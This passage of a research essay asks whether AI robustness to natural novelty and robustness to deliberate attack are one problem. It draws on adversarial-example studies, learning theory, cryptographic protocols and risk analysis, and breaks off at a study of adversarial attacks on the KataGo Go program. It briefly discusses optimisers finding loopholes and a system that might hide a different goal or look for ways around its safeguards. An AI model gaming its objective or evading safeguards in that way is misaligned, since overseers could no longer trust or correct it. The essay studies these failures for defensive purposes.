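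They conclude that the two research communities "seem to be attacking essentially the same problem in two different ways". The evidence for this is good for Gaussian noise, which is equally likely to change an input in any direction. But most natural novelty, such as fog, a new road layout or a shopping agent, changes inputs in a few particular ways, which the derivation does not cover. In the same experiments, training networks against attacks made them perform worse in fog.

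### How large a learned concept is

If the underlying problem is a mismatch between learned and intended concepts, it should be possible to measure that mismatch. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to do this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* by finding images that a network confidently classifies as cats. They started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the network's probability for "cat", keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the probability passed 0.9. They repeated this from fresh noise to collect many such images. For most networks, the images look like only noise to a person.

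The researchers then estimated how many independent directions the collection varies in. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is (Σ*λ*)²/Σ*λ*², where each *λ* is the variance along one of the collection's principal directions. It equals *k* when the variance is spread evenly over *k* directions, and is close to 1 when a single direction dominates. For an ordinary network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a class, it was about 10. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The paper's headline comparison of 3,060 with about 20 takes one figure from each method. The gap is about 300-fold when both figures are participation ratios, and at least 25-fold when both come from the distance-based method.

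Larger images gave similar results. For a standard ImageNet network, the learned concepts filled over 130,000 of the 150,528 input dimensions. In CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, a meaningless string of letters had as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom".

A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model that treats the region as an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072, its average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. The squared distance between two random images is about 512. A photograph of a dog would therefore be close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat, and an attacker would need to make only a small change to get from one to the other.

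If this explanation is right, networks that are harder to attack should have lower-dimensional concepts. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them trained to resist attack, dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and the distance from a random image to the region grew. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under strong attacks limited to small pixel changes. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 for photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, some images from the lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer.

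The pattern is only a correlation, since none of the developers had trained a network specifically to reduce dimension. The neighbour-based figures are lower bounds, the sampling failed for two combinations of network and class, and every test used images. The sampling may also produce part of the correlation. The starting noise varies in all 3,072 directions, and the finished images keep almost all of that variety when the network is fragile, because a slight change is enough to reach 90% confidence. A robust network requires larger changes, which could remove more of the variety. Dimension and ease of attack would then partly measure the same thing. The study supports the claim that attacks exploit concepts that are far too broad, but it includes no natural shifts, so it doesn't show how many failures on ordinary novel inputs have the same cause.

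### Search without an attacker

Novelty and attack are also hard to tell apart when software finds the inputs that a model misjudges. Suppose a payment processor trains a program to increase the share of payments that banks approve. The program might learn to describe payments in ways that lower the bank's risk score, for fraudulent payments as well as legitimate ones. Nobody at the processor wants fraud to succeed, so if intent is the test, this is novelty and not an attack. But the bank would still receive inputs that were selected because its model misjudges them.

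Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a wiki article written mainly by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and last updated in 2017, argues that in AI more capable than people, powerful optimisation inside the system "produces a lot of the same failure modes as arise in cryptography". A designer who expects a goal to produce some behaviour is implicitly claiming that every other available behaviour scores lower on that goal. A strong optimiser searching those alternatives will find any higher-scoring behaviour that the designer overlooked.

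The article's example is AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that a machine rewarded for compressing its sensory data better would do science and create art. Such a machine could score much higher by building devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and then reveal the key, because data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing. No attacker is involved, yet the designer, like a cryptographer, has to ask whether any option at all defeats the scheme. A bridge engineer has an easier task and needs to find only one design that stands up. The article recommends fixing even flaws that would appear only in very unusual conditions. If a space probe's software would crash when seven planets line up, engineers should fix it, because the crash reveals a fault in the design however unlikely the alignment is.

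Yudkowsky also says the comparison with computer security is limited, because if an AI project goes well, the system never becomes an adversary. In his view, the first line of defence is to build a system that does not look for ways around its safeguards, which a bank cannot do with fraudsters. A commenter on the article objects that it merges two worries, a system that pursues its stated goal too well and a system that ends up with a different goal, and that it asserts the similarity to computer security without defending it. The reply is that both worries require designers to search for bad options before the system does, and that a system with a different goal may hide it. This is a good reason to look for flaws early, but it does not show how often real training finds them. FAR.AI's concern about models trained to earn high scores from other models is easier to test, because researchers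 can compare those scores with human judgements.

### A shared cause without a shared cure

Even if chance failures and attacks all come from the same error set, fixing one kind may do little to fix the other. Suppose engineers reduce a model's error rate in noise from 1% to 1 in a million, with *σ* still at 0.1. Users who meet noise by chance now see 10,000 times fewer errors, and most would consider the problem solved. But by the noise formula, the distance to the nearest error has only grown from 0.23 to about 0.48, and a change of that size to a large image is still far too small to notice. Increasing the distance to 1 would require an error rate of roughly 1 in 10²³, which no test could confirm.

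Natural failures depend on how often typical inputs fall in *E*, while attacks depend on the nearest point in *E* that the attacker can reach. A repair can remove most of *E* and still leave a thin piece close by. For example, retraining on a few thousand labelled purchases by shopping agents might fix the bank's false alarms on agents. It might not fix the error a fraudster is using, and even if it did, an adaptive adversary would look for another one.

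Supporters of the one-problem view can answer that these are patches, and that a real solution would correct the concept. That may be right, but then the view is more a description of an ideal solution than a guide to current methods. If the participation ratio is a fair measure, even the most robust of the 18 networks are far from having the intended concepts.

### Natural shifts outside the assumed set

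Distributionally robust optimisation guarantees performance only for distributions inside the set, and someone has to choose the set before knowing what will happen. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse the choice of *ρ*, which controls the set's size. A small *ρ* may exclude the conditions the model eventually encounters, while a large one sacrifices performance to guard against changes that never come. They note that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the shift.

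They also find that the best method depends on what is known about the shift. Distributionally robust optimisation works better when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, which resembles the position of a defender facing an attacker with a fixed budget. When the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated, as when a company expects demand to rise but by far less than it does, an alternative called robust satisficing can do better. It limits how fast losses grow as conditions move away from the training data. People can guess the direction of many natural shifts, and preparing for the worst direction in those cases directs effort at the wrong shifts.

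Some shifts lie outside the set however large *ρ* is. For labelled data, Sinha and colleagues give an infinite cost to changing a label, because their adversary alters only the inputs. Bai and colleagues do the same. Every *Q* in the set then contains the same share of frauds as the training data, so the set would exclude the sharp fall in illicit transactions in the Bitcoin data. It would also exclude the shift caused by a new law that made some previously legitimate payments illegal.

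The formula can also fail to cover real attacks. Its adversary has a budget of *ρ*, but people who crop and re-film boxing matches may change as much of the picture as viewers will tolerate. The formula also limits only the average loss, so if a small share of payments are hostile, they can all succeed without pushing the average over the limit.

One response is to build the set around expected changes. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) lets users specify which parts of a medical dataset may change, such as patients' ages or how often doctors order a laboratory test. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) replaces abstract distances with covariate and concept shifts expected in the task. These sets should fit natural novelty better. But a set built from patients' ages offers no protection against someone who falsifies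 a scan, so a hospital worried about both needs two sets. The same mathematics applies to both, but most of the practical work is in choosing the sets.

Training for the worst case can also hurt performance on ordinary data. *DORO* (2021) found that some distributionally robust methods were less accurate than standard training and very unstable, because they concentrate on the examples with the highest loss, which include a disproportionate number of outliers. Wrong labels barely affected standard training but did much more damage to these methods. A bank would have to expect wrong labels, since some customers dispute payments they really made. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), a large comparison, suggests that better accuracy on familiar data is likely to improve accuracy after a shift. This is encouraging for natural novelty but less so for attack,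 given how easily Madan and colleagues found errors in highly accurate classifiers.

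## The case that they are two problems

A fraudster may change their purchases in response to a bank retraining its fraud model, but shopping agents do not. People who see novelty and attack as two problems start from this difference. They can accept that every failure belongs to the same error set and still argue that the task changes once the inputs depend on the defence. Their arguments come from cryptography, learning theory and the study of terrorism.

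### Checksums and secret keys

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may change the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that she calculates from the message with a public formula. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives. If the numbers differ, he knows something has changed. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a randomly scrambled message would match its checksum about once in 4.3 billion times.

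An attacker who alters the message can use the same public formula to calculate a new checksum, so Bob's check passes every time. A longer checksum would catch more random errors but would not hinder the attacker. Alice needs a message authentication code, which she calculates from the message and a key that only she and Bob have. Without the key, an attacker can only guess the code, and a guess at a 32-bit code has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. Only the authentication code stops an attacker, but tests with random noise would give it and the checksum almost the same score.

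Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by whether anyone intends the harm, and give each its own tools. They accept that the two affect each other, since an attacker who hijacks a car can make it crash. Funders sometimes make the same distinction. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded that work separately.

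The comparison shows that a good defence against noise can be useless against an attacker, but it is less helpful for finding a replacement. Bob wants exactly the message that Alice sent, and he can use a key to check whether he has it. A bank has no original to compare with a stranger's payment, and it cannot use a key to detect that a fraudster has talked a genuine customer into sending money.

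### Murphy's computer and Satan's

The idea is at least thirty years old. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Ross Anderson and Roger Needham studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify people and authorise payments. Many have only two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding errors in published ones years later. Anderson and Needham attributed this to an opponent who can alter messages at will. They compared writing a protocol for a network that such an opponent controls to programming a computer that gives wrong answers at the worst moment, which they called Satan's computer. Most engineers work on Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident. The security writer Bruce Schneier described the contrast more fully in his 2001 foreword to Anderson's *Security Engineering*, with an adversary who tries to make things fail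 "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time".

One of their examples is a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work overnight, while its mainframes were busy, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal changed the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. Honest customers could have used the machines for decades without exposing the flaw, because none of them would have used an altered card.

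In another example, Needham and a colleague proposed a protocol in 1978 for two people to confirm each other's identity. Seventeen years passed before a researcher noticed that an attacker could relay messages between two users while posing as one of them to the other. Anderson and Needham compare this with a trick pointed out by the mathematician John Conway. A weak player can take on two grandmasters at postal chess, playing white against one and black against the other, by relaying each grandmaster's moves to the other.

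Adding the users' names to the messages fixed that protocol. Learned models can rarely be repaired so cleanly, so the cases are better evidence about how long flaws can stay hidden than about how to remove them. Anderson and Needham also hoped that lessons from Satan's computer would help programmers with Murphy's. That agrees with the one-problem view, which holds that a defence against attack also protects against accidents. The two-problem view requires only that protection against accidents doesn't guarantee protection against attack, so a system can survive every accident in its tests and still be easy to attack.

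### Learning a threshold from random payments

Learning theory has a precise version of this claim. Suppose, unrealistically, that a payment is fraudulent if it is *a* euros or more and legitimate otherwise, and that a model has to learn *a*. Payments arrive one at a time. The model classifies each one and then receives the correct answer.

Let the model flag a payment only if it is at least as large as the smallest fraud so far. This model never flags a legitimate payment, and it misses a fraud only when that fraud is smaller than all the earlier ones. If the payments are random, then after *n* of them the model will misjudge the next one only if it is the smallest fraud among all *n* + 1. Any of the *n* + 1 payments is equally likely to be the smallest fraud, so

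P(mistake on the next payment) ≤ 1/(*n* + 1).

The error rate is therefore at most 1% after 99 payments and at most 0.1% after 999. Adding up the chance of a mistake on each payment gives at most about 7.5 expected mistakes in the first 1,000 payments and 14.4 in the first million. Equivalently, a learner needs on the order of 1/*ε* random examples to reach an error rate of *ε*, as Goel (2023) states in the lecture notes *Online Learning*.

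### Learning the same threshold from an adversary

Now let an adversary choose the payments. In the strategy that Sutherland and Hu (2025), in their own course notes called *Online Learning*, describe, the adversary presents the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still lie, waits for the model's answer and declares it wrong. The rules allow this as long as at least one threshold agrees with every label so far. Here are five rounds, starting with a threshold somewhere between €0 and €1,600:

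| Round | Possible range | Payment | Model's answer | Correct label | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0–1,600 | €800 | Legitimate | Fraud | €0–800 |
| 2 | €0–800 | €400 | Fraud | Legitimate | €400–800 |
| 3 | €400–800 | €600 | Fraud | Legitimate | €600–800 |
| 4 | €600–800 | €700 | Legitimate | Fraud | €600–700 |
| 5 | €600–700 | €650 | Fraud | Legitimate | €650–700 |

A threshold of €680 fits all five labels, so they follow a consistent rule, even though the model got every one wrong. Different answers would not have helped, because if the model had called the €800 payment fraudulent, the adversary would have declared it legitimate and moved on to €1,200. Goel shows that even an adversary who picks the labels at random causes a mistake in half the rounds on average. If amounts can have any number of decimal places, the range always has a midpoint, so the game never ends.

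Yet the model is learning quickly. After round 5 its estimate of the threshold is within €50, so it would get at most about 3% of payments wrong if they were spread evenly between €0 and €1,600. After ten rounds it would get about 0.1% wrong. The model could then pass a test on random payments with 99.9% accuracy, even though it had got every one of the adversary's payments wrong.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

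Theorists use a different measure of difficulty for each case. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the largest number of inputs that a family of rules can label in every possible combination. A threshold rule can label a single payment either way. But given payments of €500 and €900, no threshold makes the smaller one fraudulent and the larger one legitimate, so the VC dimension of thresholds is 1. The number of mistakes on random inputs typically grows with this dimension (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, 2023).

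The Littlestone dimension allows each input to depend on the labels before it. These inputs form a tree with a payment at the root, where each of the two possible labels leads to a different next payment. The dimension is the greatest depth of a full tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the family. The table above follows one path through the tree of midpoints. Sutherland and Hu prove that an adversary can force any learner that answers without randomness to make as many mistakes as the Littlestone dimension, and that one algorithm never makes more. For thresholds on a continuous line, the VC dimension is 1 and the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

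*The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) adds a third case, in which the learner chooses the order of the inputs. The learner then makes at most two mistakes when learning a threshold. The rule is equally simple in all three cases, but the number of mistakes depends on who picks the next payment.

In this small example, the adversary's advantage is infinite only because payments are assumed to be infinitely precise. Real payments come in whole cents, which makes the advantage finite. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, restate an older result that with *c* possible thresholds, the adversary can force exactly log₂ *c* mistakes, rounded down. There are 160,000 whole-cent thresholds from €0.01 to €1,600, so the limit is 17, not much more than the 14.4 mistakes that random payments might cause in a million rounds. For a rule with two cut-offs,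 where only amounts between them are fraudulent, their formula gives 32.

An adversary may be able to force more mistakes from a richer model. A learner that follows the majority of the rules that have been right so far discards at least half of them with every mistake, so it makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes if it starts with *N* rules. For a network with a million parameters of 32 bits each, *N* is at most 2 to the power of 32 million, so the guarantee allows up to 32 million mistakes. An adversary may be unable to force nearly that many, but the guarantee is too weak for a bank to rely on.

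The game also differs from fraud in important ways. Three of the five mistakes in the table were false alarms, which earn a fraudster nothing. But the model received the right answer after every round, while a bank may wait weeks for it. Goel and colleagues call the bounds for fully adversarial data very pessimistic and often vacuous in practice. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) describes the families with a finite Littlestone dimension as "somewhat contrived".

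Researchers have therefore studied weaker adversaries and learners that may abstain on suspicious inputs, and these changes restore guarantees closer to those for random data. One kind of weaker adversary cannot control inputs exactly, because a little random noise shifts each one. Suppose the noise moves every payment by up to €50 in either direction. Once the model has narrowed the threshold to a €1 range, a payment aimed at the middle of that range lands inside it only about once in 100 attempts. The midpoint strategy depends on precise aim, so the theory is most relevant to attackers who control their inputs closely, such as someone who types in a payment amount.

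### Why an attack has no fixed probability

Safety analysts usually estimate future failure rates from past ones. Qi and colleagues consider this reasonable for accidents, whose rates stay fairly stable once analysts have identified them. For attacks, they prefer to model the worst case, because attackers keep changing their methods.

The dispute over this is older in the study of terrorism. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, gives a widely used formula:

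Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

For a flood, threat is the chance that the river reaches a certain level in a year, vulnerability is the chance that the levee then fails, and consequence is the damage. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces the method to nineteenth-century flood forecasts for the Thames and rates the department's models of natural hazards as near the state of the art. But it rejects the formula for calculating terrorism risk, because a choice that changes one factor also changes the others.

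The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox had made this criticism two years earlier. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), he objects that the formula ignores correlations between its three factors, that the risks it gives for separate targets cannot simply be added together, and that the numbers are subjective. He also objects to directly guessing the probability of an intelligent opponent's action when an analyst could work out what the opponent would do, given its goal and what it knows.

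An invented example of a bank with two payment channels shows the effect. Fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year through the app and 100 by telephone, and each success brings in €500. They succeed 10% of the time in the app and 8% of the time by telephone, so the bank loses €50,000 through the app and €4,000 by telephone. Better checks then cut the success rate in the app to 5%. If the number of attempts through each channel stays the same, the formula predicts that total losses will fall from €54,000 to €29,000. But telephone fraud now pays better, and if everyone switches to it, the bank loses 1,100 × 8% × €500, or €44,000. It saves €10,000 instead of €25,000, and cutting the app's success rate further, to 1%, would save nothing more.

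Cox recommends a two-level model, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. The attacker's response can also help the defender. If both channels became unprofitable, attackers might stop trying altogether, and losses would fall by more than the formula predicts. Flood defences lack this benefit, because a higher levee does not reduce the rainfall.

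An attacker may also know things the defender does not. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the toll of either to 200,000. An attacker with no further information chooses B. Heavy protection against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for light protection against both.

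Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. If it will, which has a 60% chance, the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but protecting against both now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000. Protecting against both is now the better defence, although the defender's estimates haven't changed.

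Past success rates can mislead in a similar way. In another of their invented examples, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks, even though B is easier for both elite and ordinary attackers. The totals are misleading because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary ones carried out nearly all the B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% with A and 10% with B. A defender who relied on the totals would add protection against A, and if that pushed all the attackers towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

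Brown and Cox were replying to Ezell and colleagues, who had argued that every probability depends on current knowledge and that terrorism is no different from other hazards in this respect. Ezell and colleagues are partly right, because a defender can still estimate the chance of an attack given a particular defence. Brown and Cox agree that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, but they reject a single probability of attack fixed before anyone chooses the defence. A bank that takes its fraud rate from last year's records is using such a number, because fraudsters produced those records while facing last year's model.

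### Identical copies and shared errors

Engineers often guard against accidents with redundancy. If three models each misjudge 1% of payments, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Three copies of one model are no more accurate than a single copy, because all three misjudge the same payments.

Using the same model at many banks causes less trouble when nobody is attacking it. Suppose 100 banks use the same fraud model. The copies share every error, but each bank has its own customers, so an unusual payment that is misclassified at one bank is unlikely to reach the others that day. The banks' failures are therefore close to independent, even though their models are identical. A fraudster can make the copies fail together by sending the same kind of payment to every bank.

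If the shared model misses 1% of frauds, a fraudster needs 100 tries on average to find one that gets through, and that fraud then works at all 100 banks. If each bank had a different model with independent errors, the fraudster would need about 100 tries at each, or 10,000 in total. With real models from different developers, the number is probably somewhere in between, since they often learn from similar data and make some of the same mistakes.

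Anderson and Needham describe an attack on satellite television. Subscribers decoded the signal with smartcards, which broadcasters switched off when people stopped paying. Attackers obtained a secret key, possibly by probing a single card, and could use it to reactivate other people's cards. This and similar attacks cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds. *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, explains why the difference matters for incident reports. If people learn to disguise themselves from a security camera, the future harm depends on how well known the trick is and whether other products share the camera's components. A report of an ordinary accident may not include this information.

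### Natural failures that resemble attacks

Defenders of the one-problem view can reply that inputs that trigger an error sometimes become common without an adversary. Suppose many hospitals use copies of a model that reads lung scans, and a new disease appears that the model mistakes for a milder infection. Thousands of patients arrive within weeks, and every copy makes the same mistake. A rare error is now common, it occurs at many hospitals at once, and the model's past accuracy is as poor a guide to its performance as it would be under attack.

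This reply refutes part of the two-problem case. Repeated and correlated failures make attacks dangerous, but natural events can produce both. The two cases still differ after a repair. Once doctors have labelled enough scans and the developers have retrained the model, patients, unlike attackers, do not start producing inputs that the new version misreads. The improvement should last unless the disease changes.

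A defence can provoke a response that nobody planned. Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to spread. The National Research Council lists another example among the deeper uncertainties in flood analysis. Better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, so a later flood does more damage. It also notes that climate change and new development alter how often rivers flood, so natural rates are not fixed either. The important distinction is therefore whether improving a defence moves the inputs towards the errors that remain, which can happen without intent, as with bacteria, and does not happen with every hostile person.

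Many attackers seem to adapt little. According to surveys that Anderson and Needham cite, most security failures in banking systems and utility meters came from people exploiting blunders in design or management. The makers of one prepaid electricity meter protected the credit on its tokens but forgot to protect the price per unit, so a forged token could keep a meter running almost indefinitely. Qi and colleagues also describe a grey area in which casual users feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

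After each repair to its fraud model, a bank can check whether the fraudsters are adapting. If the old fraud keeps arriving and the model keeps blocking it, past records are still a fair guide to the next month. If losses return through payments that the repaired model approves, the fraudsters are responding to the bank's defences, and the bank can predict little from the error rate it measured before the repair.

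## Whether robustness to novelty carries over to attack

If novelty and attack are one problem, a model that copes well with unfamiliar inputs should also be hard to fool on purpose, and training against attacks should help with ordinary novelty. Both effects could still appear sometimes if the problems are separate, but we couldn't rely on them. Researchers have tested these predictions on image classifiers, Go-playing programs and AI agents.

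### Altered photographs and new ones

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions altered existing pictures with noise, blur, simulated fog or small adversarial changes, and others used unaltered photographs from new sources. ImageNetV2, for example, is a new set of photographs that repeats the original ImageNet test. People recognise its contents about as well as those of the original, but classifiers do worse on it.

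A more accurate classifier tends to do better on every test, so its score on new photographs is a poor measure of robustness. Suppose model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on new photographs, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the new photographs, but it has lost 14 points where A lost only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore used 78 standard models to work out what score on the new photographs to expect from a given score on the ordinary test. They call anything above that effective robustness:

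*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new photographs, and *β* gives the expected score.

Among models with extra training data or some special protection, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions such as noise and fog, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. How well a model handled new photographs was therefore almost no help in predicting how well it resisted attack. But measurement noise could have hidden a real relationship, because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied so little. Even the best of the highly accurate models had only about two points of it.

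Two other kinds of test did show some carry-over. In one, the researchers took short runs of video frames that look nearly identical to a person and scored each model on its worst frame. Models trained against attacks had 6.7 points of effective robustness on one such dataset and 4.9 on another. But that training had also lowered their general accuracy, and for one common network design the ordinary version still did better on the worst frames, by 8.5 and 0.7 points on average. The carry-over was clearer on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One model trained against attacks had 22.7 points of effective robustness there and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The link that Ford and colleagues found between noise and attack therefore seems to extend to some natural changes, but not to most of those in this comparison.

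Another dataset, ImageNet-A, shows why a fixed set of hard inputs can't substitute for an attacker. It consists of natural photographs that one network misclassified. Weaker networks scored close to chance on them. But for networks more accurate than the one used for the selection, each extra point of accuracy on the ordinary test came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. The photographs were hard mainly for the network used to select them, and an adaptive adversary would have chosen new ones.

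### When training against attacks makes novelty harder

Training against attacks can also do harm. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) distinguishes core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious features, which only accompany it in the training data. A bird's shape is a core feature, and the water behind it is a spurious one.

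To see how the harm arises, suppose a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In training, the bird's shape and its background always have the same value. Classifier A puts a weight of 1 on shape and ignores the background, while classifier B puts a weight of ½ on each, so the two give identical answers on the training data.

If an attacker can change the features by at most *ε* in ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), the score can shift by at most *ε* times the ℓ2 norm of the weights. That is *ε* for A and *ε*√(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71*ε*, for B. B is harder to attack because the attacker has to spread the same allowed change over two features, so adversarial training favours B. But when a waterbird appears on land, half of B's score supports the wrong class.

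The result depends on how the attacker is limited. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker may change every feature by up to *ε*, and the largest shift in the score is *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights. This is *ε* for both classifiers, so B has no advantage. If the numbers that describe the background were three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on the background alone would give the same answers, and the attacker could shift the score by only *ε*/3. Adversarial training would then favour a classifier that ignored the bird.

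Moayeri and colleagues derived the general version for linear models, then tested 20 image networks trained against attacks, ten with an ℓ2 limit on the attack and ten with an ℓ∞ limit. One test replaced an object's background with one from either another picture of the same class or a random picture, and compared accuracy between the two. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy more for nine of the ten ℓ2 networks than for ordinary networks, but for only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. One ℓ2 network lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart. The networks trained against attacks also did unusually badly on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, but not on images with noise or blur, which affect object and background alike.

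In another experiment, the researchers gave small training images a faint colour tint that usually matched the correct label. The more reliable the tint, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images were tinted too. This result fits poorly with the idea that attacks succeed because models rely on misleading cues, because a misleading cue improved accuracy here.

A bank could have the same problem. If its simulated attacks treated the pause before payment as hard to change, training on them could make the fraud model rely on that pause even more, although a real fraudster can easily wait. The training would help only to the extent that the simulated attacker and a real one found the same changes difficult.

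The trade-off does not always hold. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied artificial data with one core and one spurious feature. They varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the right answer and how cleanly each feature separated the two classes. They trained a linear classifier, used it to perturb the training data, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. The spurious feature agreed with the right answer in half of the test cases.

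Perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit improved accuracy on this balanced test when the training data were moderately biased. They could also help when the data were heavily biased, if the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious one. Perturbations with an ℓ2 limit brought no consistent gain. Either kind could lower accuracy when the data were heavily biased and the spurious feature was easier to learn. Adversarial training at every step gave similar results.

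This may explain why only half of the ℓ∞ networks in the earlier experiments relied more on backgrounds. But it is hard to apply because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, separability is difficult to measure in real data. A developer would have to test for the side effect directly, using inputs in which the suspected cue no longer matches the answer.

### Larger models and more data

Developers might hope that scale would improve both kinds of robustness at once. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They report that attack success falls by 3.2% for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4% for every tenfold increase in model size. These are percentage points. Attack success is the share of images that a model first classified correctly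 and then got wrong after the alteration, and the fitted line for data is

attack success (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images).

For 1.2 million images the line gives about 36%, and for 22 billion about 23%.

In this study, "attack" has an unusual meaning, because none of the image alterations was adjusted to the model under test. The alterations were random changes of colour and brightness, two families of geometric masks laid over the picture, pasted objects, the standard set of corruptions such as noise and fog, and the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. The last two are datasets that other researchers use to measure robustness to novelty. The results are therefore mostly evidence about unusual images, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave attacks that follow a model's own gradients to future work.

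Some of the apparent benefit of data also comes from model size, because developers tend to train larger models on larger datasets. When the researchers separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data reduced attack success by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 12.5. At that rate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would reduce attack success by about 2 points instead of 13. The most robust model, with an attack success rate of 10.3%, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust.

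A smaller experiment in the same study tested whether protection against one attack extends to similar attacks. The researchers retrained a standard network on images covered with geometric masks. It could then handle masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not new colours. Even under the heaviest masks, people recognised more than 93% of the objects, while the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people got right.

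Some evidence about scale comes from attacks that do adapt to the model. Zimmerli and colleagues cite an earlier study of small images in which robustness to strong, optimised attacks rose with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some altered images also fooled people. They also cite work on language models in which larger models were not consistently harder to attack but gained more from added defences.

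Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) report a more optimistic theoretical result in *Bigger Is Safer*. They consider models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and use the same kind of worst-case guarantee as distributionally robust optimisation. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they prove that the largest shift the model can safely tolerate grows at least with the square root of its capacity, measured by the size of its attention heads, so a model with 100 times the capacity could tolerate a shift ten times as large. Keeping performance steady also takes more examples in the prompt, in proportion to the square of the shift. In experiments on artificial tasks, the growth was close to the predicted square root, and results from 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters supported the theory qualitatively.

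The attacker in the theorem can only change which regression problems the model has to solve, and only within a fixed distance. The result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can write whatever they like in a document the model will read.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

Go programs are a better test than image classifiers, which still make many ordinary mistakes, of whether AI systems are vulnerable only because they are not yet good enough. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capturing groups by surrounding them and competing for territory. The rules are fixed, and each turn allows a limited number of moves. The best programs are far stronger than any human, and they learned by playing against copies of themselves, so their training already included an opponent.

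Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches through possible continuations, and each step of this search is called a visit. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

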